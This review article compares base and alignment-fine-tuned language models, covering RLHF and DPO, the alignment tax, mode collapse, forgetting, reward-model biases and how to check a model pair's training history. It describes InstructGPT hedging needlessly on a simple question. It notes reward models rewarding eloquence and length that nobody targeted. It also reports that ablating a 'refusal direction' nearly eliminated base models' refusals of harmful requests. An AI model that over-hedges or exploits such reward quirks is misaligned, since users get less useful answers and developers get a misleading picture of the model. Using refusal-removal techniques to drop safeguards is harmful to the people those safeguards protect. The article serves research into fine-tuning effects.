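# Side effects of alignment fine-tuning: comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same language model

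## Base models, alignment fine-tuning and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers usually build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code, which produces a base model. In alignment fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of, which produces an instruct model, the kind used in chat assistants. The second phase also tends to change things that nobody meant to change. To find these changes, researchers put the same questions to a pair (a base model and an instruct model made from it) and compare their answers.

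### One prompt, two models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued with "George W. Bush", then moved on to the governor of Florida that year, an executive order on faith-based organisations and an unrelated statement that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

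Both models produced the right name, but they differ in which text is a likely continuation. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes pretraining as mapping the statistical distribution of human language, so that whatever is common in the training text becomes common in the output. On the web, an instruction often appears in a list of other instructions. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave OpenAI's base model GPT-3 a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. Given a question about a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options, though it did answer the question in about half of the attempts. Ouyang and colleagues warn that such samples understate GPT-3's abilities, because the prompts were not formatted as a series of questions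 and answers. A strange reply from a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge or trait in question.

### The stages of a recipe

A recipe is the whole set of data, methods and settings that turns a base model into an instruct model. Ouyang and colleagues fully describe the best-known early recipe, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, the instruct version of GPT-3.

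Alignment fine-tuning starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a collection of prompts, and the developer continues next-token training on those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them generated by other language models. SFT rewards the model for reproducing each example answer token by token, so it rewards matching the answer's length, tone and any opinions as well as its correctness.

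Next comes a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l*, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Nothing in the formula records why the labeller preferred one answer, so any feature that goes along with being preferred can earn a higher score. Nor do the preferences belong to humanity at large: OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

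In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty for drifting from the SFT model limits this adjustment, so the result is roughly the SFT model's probabilities, shifted towards high-reward answers. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the resulting models are also called PPO models.

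Many later recipes skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using an ordinary classification loss instead of reinforcement learning. The model is still trained to favour the answers that labellers chose.

The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no labeller. A program checks the result, such as the number at the end of a maths problem or whether code passes its tests, and the model is rewarded for correct results. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts for this stage, which has grown since then. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at 147,000 hours of GPU time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

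The labels "base" and "instruct" don't show which training stages a model has been through. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three stages for the base model alone: pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. The family then splits into a Think model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct model. Each goes through SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct model starts from the Think model's stage checkpoint after SFT (a copy saved between two stages), not from the base model. It then trains on about 2.2 million further examples without reasoning traces. Comparing Olmo 3 Base with Olmo 3 Instruct therefore measures the combined effect of reasoning training and chat training.

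People disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. The LIMA paper proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning only teaches it which format to answer in. If that were right, most side effects would presumably also be changes in format, and a well-chosen prompt might remove many of them. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal, but he points to base models that, after reinforcement learning on maths problems, write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a broad set of reasoning tests. However, that evidence comes from training with checkable rewards, so it is less relevant to a small amount of SFT.

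### Targets and side effects

The target of a training stage is what the developer meant it to change, as shown by its data, its reward or the developer's own statement. A side effect is a change that alignment fine-tuning causes in a trait it did not target. Side effects may be good, bad or neutral.

These definitions are often hard to apply. In the most familiar statement of a target, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. These are broad terms. They take "honest" to include calibration, which means that a model should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. If Anthropic's fine-tuning made a model overconfident, it would therefore have missed its own target. The same measured overconfidence would count as a side effect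 in a model whose developer never aimed for calibration.

Developers usually publish no complete statement of what they intended fine-tuning to change. *Tulu 3* (2024) observes that new post-training techniques often appear without open data or recipes, and Lambert writes that the most complex models have been released without full details of their training. Outsiders then have to guess the intended changes from a few general sentences and from the model's behaviour, which is awkward because that behaviour is also what they are testing. Even a candid developer can leave its intentions unclear. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models, and it's not obvious which instruction defines the intended behaviour.

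Some traits result from a training target without being targets themselves. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 replied that the pumpkin was a strong magnet. InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed factors on which it might depend. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging comes partly from their instructions to reward epistemic humility, which led labellers to reward hedged answers and the reward model to learn the pattern. Hedging on such a simple question surely wasn't a target. It could be called a side effect or an overshot target, and the evidence doesn't settle which. A researcher can still report the stated target alongside the measured trait and describe the suspected route from one to the other.

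### The difference D

Whatever the label, the quantity that a comparison estimates is the same. Let *T* be a score for some trait, such as the share of correct answers, the average length of a reply or the probability of agreeing with a statement. Then

D = T(instruct) − T(base).

A positive D means that the instruct model shows more of the trait. D depends on the prompt as well as on the pair of models. Ouyang and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity scorer on text from GPT-3 and InstructGPT, both with 175 billion parameters. With no special instruction, D was only +0.003. When the prompt asked for respectful text, D was −0.037. When it asked for biased text, D was +0.115, because InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400 against GPT-3's 0.285. Someone who tried only one of these prompts could have reported that fine-tuning made the model less toxic, more toxic, or neither. The most likely explanation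 for all three figures is that InstructGPT follows instructions more closely than GPT-3, which was the goal of the fine-tuning.

A value of D can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that this instruct model scores higher or lower than this base model on this set of questions. That claim requires only a sound measurement with enough questions.

Claiming that this recipe caused the difference is a bigger step. The instruct model must descend from that base model, and nothing outside the recipe may have changed between them. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs on how well each model predicts human decisions in games. They matched every base model with an aligned model from the same provider, and they write that each comparison "directly isolates the effect of alignment". Matching by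 provider does remove the most basic confound, differences between two developers' pretraining data. But D still reflects everything the provider did between the two models, which by Shapira and colleagues' own definition typically means SFT plus some form of preference training. D therefore measures the combined effect of these steps, and "alignment" here refers to all of them together.

The broadest claim is that alignment fine-tuning in general causes the change. It needs evidence from many different fine-tuning recipes, which no single pair of base and tuned models can supply. Writers can easily make this claim without meaning to. "Fine-tuning makes models hedge", for example, covers all recipes, so the pumpkin example, which is one answer from one model, isn't enough to support it.

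### The alignment tax

Lost skills were the first side effects to get a name. Askell and colleagues described a general worry that alignment might impose a "tax", leaving aligned models weaker than raw ones. They ran a simple check without RLHF, either placing a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant in front of each task or training the model to act as though the prompt were there. On two tests of Python programming, smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, models of all sizes did slightly worse, though the formatting of the question mattered far more than the prompt did. They added that a heavier intervention might well reduce performance more.

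InstructGPT was the heavier intervention, and it caused a larger loss of performance. Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter models on public benchmarks before and after RLHF. The scores here come from few-shot tests, in which the prompt includes some solved examples. F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference answer.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF (PPO) | After RLHF with pretraining data |
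|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, picking a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether one text implies another (% correct) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

For SQuADv2, D is −17.8 points after plain RLHF. Not every skill suffered: on RTE the model gained almost ten points.

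The last column shows the results after OpenAI mixed in updates during reinforcement learning that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text, so that the model also kept training on its original task. This restored the SQuADv2 score and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. OpenAI also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. On a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, even a penalty 100 times the default failed to restore the scores, and large penalties cut the reward sharply.

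The pretraining mix didn't fully reverse the losses. Translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3, and results were worse without solved examples in the prompt, where DROP fell from 27.53 to 13.08 and recovered only to 15.23 with the mix. Still, this is good evidence that the recipe caused the losses, and better than most later comparisons offer, because OpenAI trained the versions itself from the same base models and removed most of the damage by changing one ingredient. But these experiments cover only one company's model family, so they can't show whether other developers' recipes cause the same losses.

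Ouyang and colleagues also found a change that is hard to describe as a lost skill. They used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs for detecting social bias, and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the two sentences in a pair, in bits of entropy (1 bit is an even split). GPT-3 averaged 0.410 bits, the SFT model 0.241 and the PPO model 0.326, so both fine-tuned models favoured one sentence more strongly. Adding the pretraining mix returned the average to 0.413. Research has since shifted from the skills that fine-tuning damages to other changes in behaviour, and the term "alignment tax" is now used for these too. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) apply it to a decline in how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments.

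## Predicting which untargeted traits will move

OpenAI ran benchmarks after training InstructGPT and found that its reading and translation scores had dropped. But a language model has far more traits than anyone can measure, and a researcher who measures a hundred of them will see a few move by chance. It is safer to specify beforehand a trait, the direction D should move, and a result that would prove the prediction wrong.

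Four mechanisms can help predict which untargeted traits will move. Training may reweight answers that the base model already gave. The reward may favour features that nobody listed. Different traits may depend on the same parts of the network, so changing one changes another. Skills that get no practice during training may fade. Several mechanisms can affect one trait at once, so it helps to work out the effect of each separately.

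### Reweighting the answers a model already gives

For a given prompt, let *p0(y)* be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer *y*, *p(y)* the probability after training, and *r(y)* the reward. RLHF looks for the *p* that maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p0(y) ).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far *p* has moved from *p0*, and *b* sets the price of moving. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation adds a term λ(Σ p(y) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each *p(y)* to zero:

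r(y) − b( log( p(y) / p0(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solving for *p(y)*, and collecting everything that doesn't depend on *y* into one constant *Z*, gives the optimum:

p*(y) = p0(y) exp( r(y) / b ) / Z.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the same steps and describes the result as the base model "exponentially tilted" by the reward. The tilt multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by a factor that depends only on that answer's reward.

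For example, if the reward is 1 for a polite answer and 0 for an impolite one, and *b* = 0.5, polite answers get a factor of e², or about 7.39.

| Answer | Share before | Factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, hedged | 0.30 | 7.39 | 0.62 |
| Polite, unhedged | 0.10 | 7.39 | 0.21 |
| Impolite, hedged | 0.20 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Impolite, unhedged | 0.40 | 1 | 0.11 |

Politeness rises from 0.40 to 0.83, as intended. Hedging rises from 0.50 to 0.68, although the reward ignored it, because three quarters of the polite answers contained a hedge and only a third of the impolite ones did. In general, if *w* = exp(*r/b*), the change in a trait *T* at the optimum is

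D = Cov(T, w) / E(w),

with the covariance and the average both taken over the starting model's answers. So the sign of D depends on whether the trait went along with the reward before training began. A researcher can sample a few hundred answers from the starting model, score them for politeness and for hedging, and predict the direction without touching the instruct model.

Reweighting by politeness leaves the share of polite answers that hedge at 75%, however small *b* is, so overall hedging can't exceed 75% either. If the instruct model hedges in 90% of its polite answers, the prediction has failed, and something other than a reward for politeness must have raised the figure. For InstructGPT's hedging, a likely cause is OpenAI's instructions to its labellers.

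The formula has two limitations when applied to a real pair of models. RLHF usually starts from the SFT model, so a prediction from the base model leaves out the effects of SFT. Also, *p\** is the result of training perfectly to completion, which real training doesn't achieve.

### Does the objective itself reduce variety?

The same formula has started an argument about variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers by dividing one optimal probability by the other, which cancels *Z*:

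log( p*(y1) / p*(y2) ) = log( p0(y1) / p0(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) ) / b.

If the starting model gave both answers the same probability and one earns 0.1 more reward, that answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at *b* = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting. When the two rewards are equal, as they are for two correct solutions to a maths problem, the last term is zero and the ratio doesn't change. A correct but unusual solution therefore stays just as unlikely relative to the usual one, even if *b* is lowered. In the summary of their 2026 conference version, GX-Chen and colleagues call collapse "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution". If so, more data or a better optimiser wouldn't prevent it.

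*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to claim the opposite, that the penalty prevents collapse because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum. Both claims follow from the same formula. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible, but nobody will ever sample it, so GX-Chen and colleagues' claim is more useful for comparing the outputs of two models. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes.

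The case of equal rewards is less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to produce 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of penalty strengths and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. According to the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not have changed, so the runs lost more variety than the objective requires, unless the starting model already produced 1 nearly every time.

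Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a plausible reason. With right-or-wrong rewards, as *b* shrinks towards 0, the optimum approaches the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the proportions among the right ones unchanged. A real network often can't represent that distribution exactly, but it can easily put all its probability on one right answer. When *b* is small, any gain in correctness outweighs any loss of variety, so training drifts towards that single answer. Dymetman built a toy example with three-symbol sequences that were valid if the first symbol matched the last, as in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model saw only the previous symbol at each step, so it couldn't enforce the rule properly. With a very weak penalty, it put 99.6% of its probability on one sequence. Dymetman calls the general conclusion a qualitative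 prediction, not a guarantee.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that start out rare, so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability, and many of their runs then produced 1s and 2s about equally. This result shows that the objective matters, but not that it alone caused the original collapse. They also find that the penalty's strength and the scale of the rewards matter more than the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) think the choice of divergence deserves more attention, and propose alternatives to the standard one to prevent both lost variety and forgetting.

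For D, this suggests a loss of variety where the penalty is weak and rewards differ, or where the starting model already leaned towards one answer. The loss need not be large in every case. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model on open-ended requests with two standard algorithms, the average number of distinct kinds of answer fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one and 3.88 with the other. Both changes were well within the margin of error, although a measure of differences in meaning did fall. If the full loss of variety already appears after SFT, before any reward is used, that would count against this explanation for that training recipe.

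### Rewards for features that nobody listed

A reward model trained on labellers' choices can reward features the developer didn't intend it to, such as an answer's length, a familiar phrase or an opinion the labellers shared. If a feature appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, it should become more common in the instruct model. Where the preference data is public, anyone can count how often a feature appears in each set of answers beforehand.

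*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how features of a text affect its score from two reward models. Both came from the open project OpenAssistant, and only one was trained on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of texts meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in the dataset for helpfulness, harmlessness and 17 untargeted features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how many points each feature adds to the score when the prompt and the other features stay the same.

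The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to 2.09, so the dataset had its intended effect. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2. In the reweighting formula with *b* = 1, this multiplies the likelihood of an eloquent answer, relative to an otherwise equal plain one, by about 2.2. The reward model also gave lower scores to text that presented the assistant as human, so a chat model trained with it would presumably talk less about its own feelings.

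But the premium for eloquence was already 1.40 in the earlier reward model, so the Anthropic dataset didn't create it and seems to have shrunk it. The source must be the earlier training data or the underlying network, and counting features in the Anthropic dataset alone would have missed it. Preference data therefore helps predict which traits will move, but the reward model's scores are a better predictor.

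The reward model also scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may come from labelling errors. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with it, and in 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. All of these figures depend on one language model's labels and on small reward models with 435 million parameters, and Revel and colleagues measured the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of a chat model trained on them. The account would be weakened if a trait moved even though the corresponding feature appeared equally often in chosen and rejected texts and did not raise the reward model's score.

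Even a perfect record of people's preferences wouldn't pass into the model unchanged. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show this with two answers to one prompt. Say that a prompt asks for a drink, the starting model favours coffee over tea by 90 to 10, and labellers prefer tea by 60 to 40. If the reward reflects that split exactly and *b* = 1, the tuned model recommends coffee with probability

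(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

The majority of the labellers are overruled, and their preferences stop mattering as the starting model's split approaches 100 to 0. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme "preference collapse" and warn that it could erase minority opinions. If they are right, D will be close to zero on questions where the starting model was already lopsided, even if the labellers were evenly divided. An instruct model that matched the labellers on those questions would be evidence against this.

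The algebra is sound, but the evidence about opinions is weaker. Xiao and colleagues generated two random answers per prompt with Llama-2-7B and with OPT-1.3B, two models from Meta. The starting model very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's split was more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since an answer's total probability shrinks with every added token. Two answers of different lengths will therefore look lopsided whatever opinions they express. A single opinion can also be worded in thousands of ways, so a lopsided split between two texts doesn't show that the model favors one opinion over the other to the same degree.

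Their remedy replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability out, so that the starting model's leanings would no longer affect the optimum. On OPT-1.3B the text became incoherent. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, was about 2,344, compared with 7 for ordinary RLHF. They then had to restrict the new term to answers that the starting model already found fairly likely. On Llama-2-7B, the restricted version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Evidently the starting model keeps the answers readable as well as passing on its biases.

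### Traits that share a representation

The reweighting formula applies to one prompt at a time, so if a developer rewards politeness only in replies to customer complaints, the formula doesn't predict how the model will later answer a question about whether fish feel pain. But the network uses the same weights for both. It represents a trait as a pattern of activity across many internal units, and where the patterns for two traits overlap, strengthening one will tend to shift the other, even on prompts unlike any in the training data. Traits that overlap in the base model should therefore move together.

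In 2026 researchers at Anthropic developed a version of this idea called persona selection. On this view, a network that learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people learns to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning mostly selects one of them, the helpful assistant. If this is right, the instruct model also acquires that character's other habits, including ones that no labeller saw. In related work, researchers look for an "assistant axis", a direction in the network's internal activity that separates assistant-like characters from the rest.

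Suppose, for example, that a base model answers half the time like a tactful counsellor, who agrees 70% of the time that fish feel pain, and half the time like a blunt expert, who agrees 40% of the time. Overall, the base model agrees 55% of the time. If rewarding polite replies to complaints raises the counsellor's share of answers to 80% on every topic, agreement about fish rises to 64%, even though the training didn't cover fish.

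It's easy to invent a character afterwards that fits any set of changes. To avoid this, researchers can write down the character's traits first, perhaps by having the base model continue text attributed to a counsellor, and then check all of them. If agreement about fish rises but the counsellor's vocabulary and attitude to risk don't appear, selection of that character is a poor explanation. Prompts far from the training data make the best test, because reweighting alone can produce the same result on familiar prompts. Researchers can also train one trait deliberately and see whether the others change.

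### Skills that get no practice

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for things it learned in pretraining. If the fine-tuning data doesn't exercise a skill, nothing in training corrects the damage to it. Skills the data leaves out should therefore decline, while those it exercises should decline less or improve. Mixing pretraining data back in should help lost skills recover. When OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, performance recovered on some benchmarks but fell short on others.

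Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting in nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after a stage of training, on about 100 sub-benchmarks. They defined forgetting as the share of questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. Comparing average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others has the same score as before.

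Lucky guesses inflate that share, so they subtract an estimate of the flips that guessing would produce. With *k* options and accuracies *a* before and *a′* after, the correction is

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − a′).

For a four-option test on which a model scores 70% both times, this comes to 0.1 × 0.3, or 3% of the questions.

The instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 showed low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means between 10% and 20% of questions. Forgetting was worst for culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved substantially. Models trained for reasoning directly from the base model showed a similar pattern, with high forgetting for culture and large gains in mathematics and logic. This pattern fits the mechanism fairly well, because chat and reasoning data contain plenty of mathematics and probably few obscure cultural facts. Larger models generally forgot less.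 The forgetting was also milder than in most of the earlier experiments that Harmon and colleagues list, many of which reported severe forgetting after fine-tuning that didn't follow the widely used recipes.

Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that "forgetting" may be too strong a word for some of this, because a model can fail to produce a fact under one prompt while still storing it. The worst case among their reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, did worse in many categories mainly because it ignored the prompt and sometimes wrote random multilingual text. Their base models also saw solved examples in the prompt while the instruct models saw none, so the prompt changed along with the training. And because the models sampled their answers with some randomness, a model can miss a question it usually gets right even without further training, which the correction for guessing doesn't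 account for.

Adding solved examples to the prompt can help distinguish forgetting from a change in how the model responds. If the examples restore the correct answers, the model still has the knowledge and the side effect is in how it responds. If they don't, but including the old data in training does, forgetting is the more likely cause. Forgetting also can't explain gains, such as InstructGPT's on RTE.

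### A prediction that could have failed

Shapira and colleagues show how to make a prediction based on the reward falsifiable. They reasoned that preference training favours behaviour that evaluators approve of, such as cooperation and fairness, whereas people playing repeated games also bluff and retaliate. They therefore expected instruct models to be worse than base models at predicting human choices in games with many rounds. If they had stopped there, a poor result for the instruct models would have fitted many explanations, including that fine-tuning simply damages a model's ability to predict people.

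They also predicted that instruct models should do at least as well as base models, and perhaps better, in one-shot games and simple choices between lotteries. In these settings there is no history to provoke retaliation, and people stay closer to what textbook theory recommends. General damage would lower instruct models' scores in both settings, so only a loss in one and a gain in the other would favour the explanation based on approval.

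## Choosing a pair and checking how each model was trained

To test a prediction like this, a researcher needs a pair of models whose training history they have checked. Most of the evidence is in developers' technical reports and model cards (the descriptions developers post with a model's weights), though rarely all in one place.

Before any testing, a researcher should check, in this order, whether the instruct model descends from this exact base checkpoint, what else the developer did between the two, which training stages the recipe included, and whether the data and the checkpoints from each stage are public. The order matters because a researcher can't measure D with a pair that fails the first check, whereas missing data only makes D harder to explain.

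### Descent

A model's name doesn't reliably show which base model it was trained from. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) offers a model called Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, but the base models listed in *Olmo 3* are all named Olmo 3, not Olmo 3.1. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide either, since Tülu 3 comes from Ai2 and its base model from Meta.

Model cards often list the parent model and the training data, but even careful developers make mistakes in these fields. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Instruct DPO* correctly lists the Instruct model's SFT checkpoint as the parent, but it lists the Think model's preference data as the dataset. According to the technical report, the Instruct model has its own preference dataset. The table of stages in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* shows the Instruct model's SFT directly after the base model and omits the reasoning SFT that came first. When a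 card and a report conflict, the report is usually safer because it describes what the team did and why.

The base model also has to be the checkpoint that fine-tuning started from. For Olmo 3, that is the last of the many base checkpoints Ai2 has published from different points in training.

### What else happened in between

Developers usually pretrain on fairly short texts, because training on long ones takes more compute, and extend the model's context window later. Ai2 extended Olmo 3's from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. If the developer does this before releasing the base model, both models in the pair share the extension and it can't affect D. *Olmo 3* reports that this step came before midtraining for Llama 3.1 and after midtraining for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. For GLM 4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it reports that the step came after SFT and used 100 billion tokens, so D for GLM 4.5 would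 include the effects of that training.

Merging, or averaging the weights of several training runs, can also affect D. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes a 7-billion-parameter base model made by averaging three midtraining runs that took their data in different orders. For the Olmo 3 32B base, Ai2 merged two midtraining runs with different seeds, and the merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher than the separate runs on a group of maths tests. If a developer merges models during fine-tuning, the merging alone may therefore account for a D of two or three points on such a test. Merging before the base release doesn't distort the comparison, provided the researcher uses the merged checkpoint.

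Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output, is harder to separate from the recipe because it's often part of it. For much of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, Ai2 used answers from Qwen3 32B as the preferred ones and answers from Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones. For other pairs, it used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. Any habit that distinguishes the larger Qwen model from the smaller one can therefore become a "preference", although no person expressed it. One such habit was length. In about a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer. Ai2 noticed this and limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. Olmo may have picked up other habits that Ai2 didn't notice, so part of D could come from Olmo becoming more like Qwen.

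Documentation is essential because the finished model may show no outward sign of a training stage. Ai2 compared versions of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B with and without the earlier reasoning SFT. Reasoning SFT raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8, but the answers stayed about as short and contained no leftover reasoning, so someone who only chatted with the model would have no reason to suspect this training.

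### Base models that already behave like assistants

Some recent base models have already been trained on instruction-style text. Olmo 3's main pretraining run is followed by a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens. About 6% of the midtraining text is instruction data and 8% is written-out reasoning, most of it generated by other models. The instruction data includes 1.1 billion tokens from Tülu 3's SFT examples.

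Ai2 included this material to prepare the base model for fine-tuning. When Ai2 left it out of an intermediate version of the mix, the average score on its tests for base models fell from 50.7 to 48.8, so a developer has good reason to keep it. Ai2 also tried leaving the chat template's special markers in the Tülu 3 examples. The base model then wrote the markers into its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program couldn't find the answers. The final version separates the turns with blank lines instead. The absence of chat markers in a base model's output is therefore no evidence that it was never trained on chats.

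A developer who collects web text will also pick up some ChatGPT answers without meaning to, because people have been posting them online since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested how far base models already behave like assistants. They gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted as refusals any answers that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harm. This method misses refusals with unusual wording. Kissane and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact rates, because small edits to the prompt can greatly change a base model's answers.

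They also computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models nearly eliminated refusals. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. For these two models, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had.

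Leaked ChatGPT text can't be the whole reason that base models refuse harmful requests, because nearly all of LLaMA 1's training text predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half of them. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction from LLaMA 1 didn't stop its refusals. In a follow-up test reported in the discussion below the post, the older base model Pythia 12B had a refusal rate of 13%. The rate rose to 100% when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite AI assistant, although many of these refusals were claims not to understand or not to be able to help. Assistants in ordinary writing presumably refuse harmful requests too, and a model can learn to do the same by predicting that text.

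Developers' choices about pretraining data may add to the effect. Prompted by a comment from the researcher Lawrence Chan, Kissane and colleagues warn that modern pretraining data may be filtered or partly synthetic. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and Alibaba pretrained Qwen2 partly on instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. Filtering alone could raise the refusal rate, because deleting passages in which someone complies with a harmful request leaves refusals as a larger share of the remaining text.

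*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) provides more recent evidence from a study of models trained to comply with every request. One experiment fine-tuned open base models only on harmless maths conversations. The resulting models also followed instructions on other topics, and some often refused harmful requests, although the maths data had nothing to do with refusal. Persona selection would explain this if refusal is one of the assistant character's habits. Whatever the explanation, a rise in refusals between the base and instruct models doesn't show that the recipe's safety data caused it.

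How much this matters for D depends on the question. As a measure of what the recipe added to this particular checkpoint, D remains accurate. As a measure of what happens when a developer turns a model of ordinary text into an assistant, it is biased. Let "clean" stand for a hypothetical base model that never saw assistant-like text. Then

T(instruct) − T(clean) = D + ( T(base) − T(clean) ).

If the assistant-like text moved the trait in the same direction as the fine-tuning did, D is too close to zero. From the averages in Kissane and colleagues' test, D for refusal is 42 points. If a clean base model refused 13% of harmful requests, as Pythia did, the full change would be 77 points and D would miss nearly half of it. (Pythia is an older and weaker model, so 13% is only a stand-in.)

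The bias can also go the other way. Suppose chatbot text in the pretraining data lengthens a base model's answers from 100 words to 150, and fine-tuning then shortens them to 120. D is 120 − 150 = −30 words, even though the instruct model's answers are still 20 words longer than those of a base model trained without chatbot text.

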